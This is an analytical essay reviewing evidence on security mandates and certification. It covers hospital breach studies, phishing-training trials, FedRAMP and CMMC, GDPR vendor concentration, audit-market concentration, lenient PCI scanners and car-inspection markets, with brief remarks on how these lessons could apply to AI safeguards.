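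Across all hospitals, those with more security products had more breaches. Angst and colleagues estimated that each additional product was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The risk rose steeply in one group, which they labelled symbolic adopters, and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other, which they labelled substantive adopters, meaning hospitals that had built security into their routines.

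This reasoning is partly circular. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the products. The model classified hospitals as symbolic adopters because their breach records got worse, so those records cannot also prove that symbolic adoption causes breaches.

A second step gives the labels better support. Angst and colleagues had used organisational theory to predict seven kinds of hospital that would adopt security symbolically, and they were right about all but teaching hospitals, which tended to fall in the substantive group. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, part of smaller hospital systems and slower to take up new technology. But small, old hospitals may also have more breaches because they have old computers and little money, whatever their attitude to security.

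The study also gives little support to the idea that security products work well once a hospital takes them seriously. Angst and colleagues found no fall in breach risk among substantive adopters. Their coefficients imply that, in every year of the study, an extra product was associated with a larger increase in breach odds for substantive adopters than for symbolic ones, although the estimate for the symbolic group is very imprecise.

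The researchers checked whether breaches were leading hospitals to buy security products, rather than the products leading to breaches. They compared purchases in one year with breaches in the next, and breaches with later purchases, and the results barely changed. Other explanations are possible. The researchers suggest that publicising new defences may attract hackers, and that more protection may signal more data worth stealing. A hospital with better tools may also notice more of its breaches.

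*Where is IT in Information Security?* reached a milder conclusion outside health care. It covered 260 US-listed companies over eight years and found that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless a company also raises its security awareness. That fits Lane's view of website filters, though awareness, like good management, is hard to separate from everything else a well-run company does.

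### Spending by choice and under the law

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson used similar hospital data and found that security products did help. Spending before any breach was associated with fewer security failures, while spending after a breach made no measurable difference. Johnson describes the sample as 2,386 American hospitals over five years in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

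Part of the conflict with Angst and colleagues may come from how each team counted breaches. Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital system against every hospital in the system, because most of the hospitals shared an index of patients. This gave them 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had only 234 from the same databases. Neither method is obviously wrong, but a result that depends on this choice is not very solid.

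In an appendix, Kwon and Johnson repeat their analysis with spending measured in money. Each unit of proactive spending went with a failure rate 4% lower among organisations under no legal pressure, but only about 1% lower among those under it. The difference between the two groups is less than two standard errors from zero, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Opponents of mandates can cite that finding, but in the same analysis the law itself was associated with far fewer failures. In the model, the failure rate for an organisation that spent nothing on security is roughly 80% lower under the law. Few hospitals spend nothing, so the exact figure should not be taken literally. The advantage shrinks as spending rises, which suggests that the law helped most where organisations spent least on security.

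Selection could explain why voluntary spending looks better. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for it, but an organisation that invests voluntarily probably has better managers, who would get more out of any software. If so, forcing the rest to spend would not give them the volunteers' results. It might still leave them better off than before, and a regulator would care more about that than about how they compare with the volunteers.

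An earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), supports this reading. It examined 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved actual security in those with immature security operations but had no effect in those with mature ones. Its method allows for influence in both directions, since a breach can also lower a hospital's compliance. However, the study measured compliance by each hospital's own perception, and a hospital may think better of its compliance simply because it has had no breaches.

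If mature organisations gain nothing from compliance, it may be because they already do more than the rules require. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 American security professionals in sectors such as health care and finance. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were enough for even baseline security, and 37 said their organisations had gone further, often by adding measures such as multi-factor login. This is some evidence that a minimum standard doesn't stop companies from doing more. But the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and referrals, so they probably reached mostly organisations that care about security and few that do the bare minimum.

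Certification had mixed effects on data breaches in a large federal programme. To encourage electronic health records, the government asked hospitals to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of them, which included protecting patient data. Hospitals that attested to the first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term than similar hospitals that did not, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and eventually fell, while malicious ones showed no link to attestation.

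These comparisons matched hospitals on their recorded characteristics and looked at how each group changed over time, so a permanent difference between the groups should not distort the result. A temporary difference could still distort it if, for example, a hospital attests in the year it hires a new security chief and the chief is the real cause of the improvement.

### Training staff to spot fake emails

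Phishing training is one of the few security products that researchers have been able to test by assigning people at random. Phishing emails trick readers into clicking a dangerous link or giving away a password. Companies train staff to recognise them partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and a multi-billion-dollar industry sells the training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employees were randomly divided into five groups and got a fake phishing email in each of eight monthly campaigns during 2023. In four of the groups, those who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error message and got no training. Because the groups were random, selection bias cannot explain the main result.

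On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Which email they received made a much bigger difference, as these examples show. The right-hand column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
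| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

A reduction of 1.7 points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose a criminal emails ten employees, each with a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 65%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, that falls only to 58%. With a hundred emails, at least one click is practically certain with or without the training.

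Although the hospital had adopted the training, most employees hardly saw it. Only people who clicked received any, about one in ten in a typical campaign. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them.

People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but selection may explain the difference. Although the hospital assigned the lessons at random, employees chose whether to finish them, and the conscientious ones may have been less likely to click anyway, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Among people who completed lessons on static web pages, those who finished more of them were more likely to click later.

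The medical centre also made every employee take a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked. This part of the study was not a randomised trial, though the timing of the course mostly followed each employee's start date, which should have little to do with their caution about emails. The test is also weaker because everybody had to take the course. The researchers could see whether its effect faded, but could not compare trained employees with people who had never taken it, so they could not have detected a small permanent benefit.

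*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better outcome. It followed more than 1,300 employees of one organisation through a year of fake emails and immediate feedback. The share who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The improvement may be real, but the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group to show how much of it the training caused. At UC San Diego Health, the click rate varied from under 2% to over 30% depending on the email, so a company could halve its rate just by sending less convincing fakes.

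Earlier trials had conflicting results. Ho and colleagues describe one with 14,000 corporate employees in which trained people did slightly worse than untrained ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training can make employees overconfident and that rewards did not help. But *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a field experiment with 355 university students, faculty and staff in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible than either training in rules or no training. The content of a course therefore seems to matter. A rule that only requires staff training gives an employer no reason to look for the better kind, especially if it costs more.

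### Mandates that seem to have worked

Some mandates have a better record. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some of its contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over user accounts and defences against malicious software. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims than those without.

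Selection surely accounts for some of that. An organisation that seeks a certificate is likely to be more careful than one that doesn't, and insurers' customers are not typical companies. But even if carefulness alone halved an organisation's claims, certified organisations would still make 84% fewer claims than equally careful ones without a certificate. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference, though claims data alone cannot rule that out.

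The apparent success is more surprising because the basic certificate relies on a self-assessment questionnaire, which an assessor then reviews. *The Economics of Assurance Activities* (Such, Gouglidis and colleagues, 2015), written for a project funded by the British government, reports a survey in which 115 people, mostly security practitioners, rated ways of checking security. They put reviews of self-assessment forms among the least effective methods and among the cheapest. They rated simulated attacks by hired testers as the most effective but expensive. These ratings are only opinions, but if they are right and certified organisations really are safer, the benefit probably comes from the protections themselves rather than from the check. Four of the five protections depend heavily on how an organisation runs its own computers, so it cannot get them just by buying a product.

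American federal agencies have faced stricter orders. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies a year to adopt the strictest setting of an email-authentication system called DMARC. Under that setting, an agency publishes an instruction in the internet's public address records telling other mail systems to reject messages that forge its address. Most agency domains had made the change by around the deadline. Anyone can look up the instruction, so an agency cannot easily pretend to comply. Mail systems that honour it reject the forgeries whether or not the agency's staff care about security. DMARC does not stop messages sent from a similar-looking address that a criminal has registered.

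In November 2021 the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting and ordered civilian agencies to fix them, with deadlines of about two weeks for newer flaws. Installing a fix removes that particular flaw, and a scan can usually confirm that an agency has done so. The list also focuses agencies on flaws that attackers use, whereas a general duty to keep software up to date might have them spend their time on thousands that nobody exploits.

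An agency that complied with either order had removed a specific weakness. An inspector can't conclude as much from the purchase of a filter or attendance at a course. It is much harder to estimate how many break-ins the orders prevented, because they applied to civilian agencies generally, which left no similar group for comparison, and because attackers who could no longer use one flaw could look for another.

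## Do security mandates favour established suppliers?

A security mandate can make buyers safer and still protect established suppliers from competition. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to find that established suppliers gained, that the mandate caused the gain, and that the gain was not simply due to better products. Most of the evidence covers only some of these points.

### How a rule can keep newcomers out

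The cost of certification is largely fixed, so it burdens small vendors most. Suppose certifying an AI firewall costs $1 million and each customer brings in $10,000 a year after the cost of serving it. A vendor with 100 customers would need a year to recover the cost of certification, while one with 1,000 would need about five weeks.

| Customers | Certification cost per customer | Time to earn it back |
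|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50,000 | 5 years |
| 34 | $29,400 | Just under 3 years |
| 100 | $10,000 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | About 5 weeks |

A security mandate can shut a start-up out of the market or give it a reason to enter, depending on how many customers certification brings. If the certificate lasts three years, a vendor that stays at 20 customers loses money on it. But the mandate also leads buyers to look for certified products, and if that brings the vendor 14 more customers, it recovers the fee.

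Waiting for certification can cost a supplier more than the certification fee. A start-up that spends $200,000 a month on staff spends $3.6 million during an 18-month wait in which it cannot sell, while the incumbent sells the version it certified earlier. If every update needs a new check, the incumbent also has a reason not to update.

A standard that specifies one type of product can exclude others that work better. Under a rule that requires "a filter on prompts and replies", a start-up would get no credit for software that stops a bank's AI assistant from moving money without human approval, even if that software prevented more fraud than a filter would. Large vendors can also afford to send staff to the committees that write the standards.

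Approved lists save purchasing officers the trouble of looking further. This hurts any vendor still waiting for approval but may help a small vendor already on the list, because it holds the same certificate as its largest rival.

Bundling is harder for a newcomer to overcome. A large supplier that already provides a bank's email and storage may add a certified AI firewall to the contract for very little. A rival then has to persuade the bank to pay for a second firewall that auditors won't require. Large suppliers bundle without mandates too, but an undemanding mandate makes the bundled product good enough to comply.

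### FedRAMP and its queue

FedRAMP, the federal approval programme for cloud services, is the clearest example of the effect of waiting. Under the traditional process, a provider had to hire an outside assessor, write a security plan, and then either queue for review by a joint board of agencies or find one agency to sponsor it. According to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP*, the board typically reviewed three providers a quarter.

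Sponsorship suited firms that already sold to the government. *Cloud Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes it as an option for providers that want to use an existing relationship with an agency. Sponsoring a service also cost the agency money, usually between $69,000 and $400,000 by the agencies' own estimates, so it had little reason to sponsor an unfamiliar firm. Agencies' and providers' estimates of total costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they disagreed about what to count. Some older suppliers avoided the process altogether. Agencies were still using unapproved services, and one reason officials gave was that the services predated FedRAMP.

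FedRAMP's approved list grew slowly. It had 239 providers at the end of fiscal 2021, according to legislation in the U.S. Congress. GAO reported 300 approved services in April 2023, and the total was still below 350 in July 2024, after ten years, according to FedRAMP's own *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

FedRAMP approvals then sped up, from 49 services in fiscal 2024 to 114 for fiscal 2025 by July, when the latter figure was announced by GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme. GSA estimated that approval now took about five weeks, down from more than a year (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). The total reached 500 in about May 2026 (MeriTalk, *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*).

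Officials link the improvement to 20x, a reform that began in March 2025 and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. But only four services had been authorised through 20x by that July. The other 114 used the old route, where FedRAMP had cleared a backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). Much of the barrier was therefore the government's own queue, which it could shorten without changing the security standard. The five-week figure probably excludes the time providers spend preparing their applications.

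The changes in 20x itself may matter more for newcomers. FedScoop reports that providers will eventually no longer need an agency sponsor. When FedRAMP opened a window for new 20x listings in July 2026, it received nearly 30 requests in less than 30 days (FedRAMP, 2026). Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become compulsory from 1 January 2027 and the old route closes to new applicants on 11 June.

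The earliest entrants were not a random sample of small firms. ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Awards First 20x Authorizations to 4 Cloud Companies* names InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions, Vanta and Flock Safety. InfusionPoints and Vanta sell compliance services, so they already had experience with compliance work. The second pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first, AI services the government wanted quickly, and certain tools such as compliance software. It received 14 qualifying submissions.

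FedRAMP approved fewer than 350 cloud services in its first ten years and then more than 150 in about two. The supply of competent cloud companies is unlikely to have grown that abruptly, so the approval queue was probably keeping some of them out. However, there is no comparison group, because the rule covers the whole federal government. The number of approved services also doesn't measure market share, since agencies could choose from 500 services and still spend most of their money with three companies.

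### Certificates for products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems and firewalls. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a government body reviews the result. From July 2002, American policy required agencies to buy only evaluated security products for national-security systems. In the 2000s an evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year. The vendor might have replaced the version under test by the time it finished.

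The American scheme later wrote standard requirements, called protection profiles, for each type of product and aimed to finish evaluations within about six months. That shortened the wait, but the scheme accepts only products that fit a profile, so the maker of a new kind of product has to wait until somebody writes one.

FIPS 140 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that do the encrypting. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data. In recent years vendors have commonly waited more than a year for the government to review a laboratory's results. The delay can also affect other programmes. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* reports that FedRAMP approval depends on meeting a FIPS 140-3 requirement, and that GAO wanted the government to plan guidance for cloud providers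 on how to do so.

Small vendors can avoid the cost of FIPS validation by building an existing validated module into their product, including a free one from the open-source project OpenSSL. A single validation then serves many products, which spreads the fixed cost far more widely than one start-up could. An AI mandate could allow the same if regulators certified reusable components as well as finished products.

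Neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 has produced a clear count of suppliers before and after its mandate, and nobody seems to have compared products that needed a certificate with similar products that didn't. The argument that these programmes entrenched established suppliers therefore rests on the known costs and delays of certification, and on complaints from the vendors who bore them.

### Two markets at the Pentagon

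CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, affected competition among contractors for defence work and among assessment firms to certify them.

Defence contracting gives some support to the worry that security mandates entrench established suppliers. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains that from November 2026 many contractors that handle sensitive government information would have needed a certificate from an approved assessor, generally valid for three years. The Pentagon estimated that the first certificate would cost a small company about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration thought the total could reach $594,000, including new systems and staff. A company seeking its first defence contract might have to spend this money before it could bid, while an established contractor with a compliant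 network would not.

However, most of the larger sum pays for security that the government already required. Contractors handling this information have had to meet the underlying standard since 2017, but for eight years the Pentagon largely accepted their own claims of compliance. In a 2022 review, its inspector general found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. A company that skipped the work could underbid an honest rival, and an outside check would have removed that advantage.

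Critics of Illinois's AI law say it creates barriers for start-ups, though only the largest developers will need an outside audit. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, who objected to the audit but called the rest of the law defensible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied earlier cybersecurity purchasing rules and recommended requiring audits of AI suppliers only where the risk justifies the cost.

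The vendors in this case are the assessment firms, whose market CMMC created, and their number grew by nearly a quarter in about half a year. CyberSheath, a compliance company, counted 83 approved firms around when CMMC's first phase began in November 2025. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found 92 in December, with 28 more at some stage of approval, and ExecutiveGov reported 103 by May 2026.

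Reports conflict on whether there is a shortage of assessors. CyberSheath wrote that assessors were taking bookings six to nine months ahead. But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* calculated that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 when they had capacity for 1,496, and attributed the gap to contractors who weren't ready. Both companies sell help with compliance, so both gain if contractors feel they should start preparing soon.

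The two accounts may describe different stages of the same problem. An executive told ExecutiveGov that about 100,000 companies needed the certificate and only about 1% had it. To certify 100,000 companies every three years, assessors would have to complete nearly 2,800 assessments a month, almost twice ISI's estimate of their capacity. Assessors could have had little work at first and far too much later, when the shortage would have let established assessors raise their prices. AI auditors are also scarce, so an AI audit mandate could have the same problem.

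On 13 July 2026, before that later stage began, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, chiefly because of the burden on small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comment, over half of them in favour of the pause. People who wanted relief had more reason to write in, so this is weak evidence of what most contractors thought. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined steps to fix the programme's long-running problems.

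Firms that had spent money to become assessors lost the guaranteed demand they had counted on. If the government withdraws a mandate, suppliers lose the head start that depended on it, and a small specialist will find that loss harder to survive than a large consultancy with other work.

### Website vendors after the GDPR

The best measurements of vendor concentration come from studies of a privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect in May 2018 and made websites more careful about the outside vendors they used, such as those that place advertisements or count visitors.

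Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 websites. A week after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

A market can become more concentrated even when its largest vendor loses customers. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Suppose one large vendor has 400 websites as customers and ten small vendors have 60 each. The large vendor's share is 40%, and the index is 40² plus ten times 6², or 1,960. If the large vendor then loses 5% of its customers and the small ones lose 25%, the large vendor's share rises to 46% and the index to about 2,390.

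In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect to six months after. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share rose in important markets such as advertising.

It is less clear whether the advantage lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, although the increase persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Measured by concentration, the GDPR entrenched suppliers in at most one part of the market.

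The causal evidence is also weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Both studies mainly compare the same websites before and after the law. Websites outside the law's reach don't provide a clean comparison, because Peukert and colleagues found that those sites also cut their vendors. The law may have influenced websites it didn't bind, or something else may have been changing at the same time.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology start-ups. They found that the EU start-ups did worse than the American ones after the GDPR took effect. But investors may have moved money from Europe to America, which would make the gap larger than the harm to European start-ups.

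The GDPR made websites wary of using vendors at all, whereas an AI security mandate would lead companies to buy from them. Nervous buyers would probably still prefer well-known suppliers, as they did under the GDPR.

### Why four firms audit almost everyone

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies and their auditors to report on internal financial controls, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Four firms now dominate the auditing of these companies, so the act looks like a classic case of entrenchment.

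A few firms dominated auditing before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. There were eight large firms in the late 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal left four. Congress passed the act in 2002, during that collapse. In 2003 GAO found that the four audited 78% of American public companies and 99% of the market by sales, but the new rules were far too recent to have caused this concentration.

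Britain offers a rough comparison, since it passed no equivalent act. A House of Lords committee reported in 2011 that the same four firms audited 99 of the 100 largest listed companies there. Large multinationals want an auditor with offices worldwide, which few firms can offer. But both countries require listed companies to be audited, so the comparison cannot rule out that compulsory auditing in general helped the biggest firms.

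The Big Four accounting firms' share of audits of the smallest public companies roughly halved between 2002 and 2006, as they focused on larger clients and the extra work created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Mid-sized auditors took on many of the clients the Big Four gave up. A mandate that gives the largest suppliers more work than they can handle may therefore help their smaller competitors.

The market for AI safeguards could become concentrated even without a mandate. Larger security companies have already been buying AI firewall start-ups, and a researcher who only compared the market before and after a new rule might blame the rule for such takeovers.

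### Were the surviving suppliers better?

Concentration is less worrying if the firms that leave do poor work. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox compared the more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley with those that stayed. They found that the auditors that left had done worse work, judging by measures such as the severity of their inspection and peer-review reports. Their former clients were also more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive.

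DeFond and Lennox's findings are good evidence that a mandate can shrink a market and improve it. They attribute the improvement to inspections, which gave weak auditors a reason to leave. A $1 million certification fee, by contrast, would drive out small vendors regardless of quality.

Security certification has sometimes missed serious flaws in products from large suppliers. In 2010 the German company SySS examined encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, all with FIPS 140-2 validation. After a user typed the right password, software on the computer sent the drive an unlocking signal. The signal was always the same, so an attacker could send it without knowing the password. The validation covered the encryption but missed this flaw, so neither the certificate nor the brand was a reliable sign that a drive was secure.

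Validation can also discourage repairs. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, said the project's module lost its validation after the project disclosed and fixed a vulnerability in it. He said companies that had validated nearly identical copies under other names kept their validations without fixing the flaw. Under those rules, a vendor that keeps quiet about a weakness may stay on the approved list longer than one that repairs it.

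Firms that want to assess contractors under CMMC must themselves meet 12 requirements (DoD Inspector General, 2025). But the Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had not effectively checked whether firms met them, as the law firm Wiley explains in its summary, *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*. The requirements could therefore discourage new firms from applying without guaranteeing that the approved ones are competent.

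Removing the barrier has not solved the quality problem either. Contractors now assess themselves, with some government spot-checks. Their scores reached a record high in 2026, but Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubt their accuracy.

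## Are testers honest when the companies they test pay them?

Even when a mandate requires an outside test, the company usually picks and pays the tester, so a tester that gives its clients failing results may soon lose business.

Who pays the tester hardly matters when the client wants the truth. A bank that hires someone to attack its AI assistant, and keeps the results to itself, gains nothing from a falsely good report. Under a mandate, the bank has to show the results to a regulator, and it may come to value a pass more than an accurate list of faults. If several approved testers compete for its business, it can also look for a lenient one.

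Charging the readers of a test report instead of the company tested is difficult. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, charged the investors who read the grades until the early 1970s, when they switched to charging the borrowers. Becker and Milbourn point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that cheap photocopying was spreading at about that time, which let investors share the grades without paying.

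### An online shop with 35 planted weaknesses

Online merchants covered by PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, generally must pass a quarterly remote security scan, which they buy from a commercial service. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a working shop website and planting 35 weaknesses in it. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and the card industry's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before it gets a certificate.

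The researchers ordered scans of the shop from six services, two of them on free trials. Services C and D used the same scanning system. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then asked for another, until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious weaknesses.

| Service | Yearly price | Approved by the card industry | Weaknesses found, of 29 | Left when certified | Found but waived |
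|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| B | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| C and D | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| E | $236 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| F | $804 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service left more weaknesses in place than one that cost a twelfth as much, and it ran the same scan as a service at a sixth of its price. A merchant who only wanted the certificate would have done best with service F, which required three fixes, while service A required 21. Service A also raised a false alarm about a feature for changing currencies, and the researchers had to spend time rewriting working code to satisfy it.

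The services seem to have missed the weaknesses through incompetence, or perhaps because they were hard to find. None of the six noticed that an attacker could type database commands into the shop's two login pages. They had apparently looked for flaws, because each sent the site at least 23,000 requests. The researchers then ran four general website scanners, and only one, a free open-source tool, found the flaw on either page.

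The services detected the weaknesses they waived. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which means automatic failure under the industry's guidelines. Two made the researchers fix it, but the other four recorded it as minor and issued the certificate. Rahaman and colleagues observe that a lax service might earn more, since a rigorous one frustrates its customers. But their experiment could not show why the four services waived the fault, and the services may have just graded it carelessly. In each row with waived weaknesses, two were ones the rules allow a merchant to leave unfixed, so the last column slightly overstates the problem.

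The four approved services had already passed a test conducted for the industry's council. When the researchers shared their results, the council said that it warns or removes scanning companies after complaints, and that it keeps changing its test so the companies can't learn the answers.

The team also ran 17 non-disruptive checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one weakness that should have disqualified them. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the most common fault, found on 63% of the sites, was a failure to verify scripts loaded from elsewhere, which a criminal can exploit only by getting a malicious script into the page. Only 5% had left a database port open, though 14% failed to force visitors onto an encrypted connection. The researchers also had to assume that the sites held certificates, because banks require them, but some merchants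 may never have sent in a report, and their banks may not have noticed.

A remote scan can't detect what a company does behind its website. Six of the planted weaknesses concerned storage, such as keeping customers' card numbers in readable form, and no scanner could have found them. Merchants report on such practices themselves in a questionnaire. In the longest version, 271 of the 340 questions concern company policies and other matters that no outside scan can verify. The experiment did not cover on-site audits, which only large merchants need. An AI tester who could only type prompts into a bank's assistant would face the same limit. The tester might find that the assistant leaks account balances, but not that half the bank's staff can read the stored conversations.

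### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

A certificate can mislead even if the certifier follows its own rules. In 2006, TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to show they met its privacy standards. For *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots check for spam and harmful downloads. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

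Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the process by which bad cars crowd out good ones in Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the certifier rejects few applicants, dubious sites become overrepresented among those with seals. Certifiers have little reason to be strict because they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection (Edelman 2006).

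TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had needed to change something first. It also called the method false and said that many of the worst offenders had already left its list, according to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006). This objection to the method had some merit, because the seal concerned privacy, and a site can keep its privacy promises while distributing software that nobody wants. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed it. But *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* still found the gap when it compared only complex commercial sites. Visitors were therefore wrong to take the seal as a general sign of safety, whether or not TRUSTe had promised that.

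In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of inventing evidence for two widely used security attestations, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. Delve denied this. It replied that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve had claimed more than 1,000 customers that January.

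The accusation against Delve is anonymous and the company disputes it, so it is weak evidence about Delve and no evidence about how common such fraud is. But it does raise a practical difficulty for buyers, who can't easily tell whether anybody checked the security itself when one company prepares the evidence and another signs the opinion.

### Shopping for a pass

Car inspections offer much better evidence of deliberate leniency, because governments keep records of millions of them. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a state-set price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages make much more from service and repairs, which come to more than $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A mechanic who wants to keep a customer can erase the fault codes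 from the car's computer before the test, or secretly test a clean car of the same model instead.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York between 2007 and 2010. The average pass rate was 93%. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which means the station passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

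Competition's effect on leniency is tiny, but it appears where owners might take their business elsewhere. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, with no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition made almost no difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages, or for cars built from 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass by erasing codes. Poor equipment or training would not produce these differences between stations and cars.

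In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found further signs of cheating when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, and it is unlikely that their owners had all repaired their engines at once.

New stations responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price. This complicates any plan to prevent entrenchment by letting in more testers, because the newcomers may have the strongest reason to be lenient.

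In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found much larger effects in Chile. Chile's government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market and chooses them by tender. About half of the more than 50 markets in the study had a single company. Between 2013 and 2024 the government added competitors in 13 markets, and the researchers compared pass rates before and after, using 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

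When a competitor opened, the overall pass rate at existing car inspection companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the companies were rejecting about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice. Fine-particle pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%. An increase is consistent with laxer inspections, but this one is surprisingly large for inspections alone to have caused, since cars are only one source of the particles.

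Most of the harm came with the first competitor, and later ones added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing companies, they also found almost no effect.

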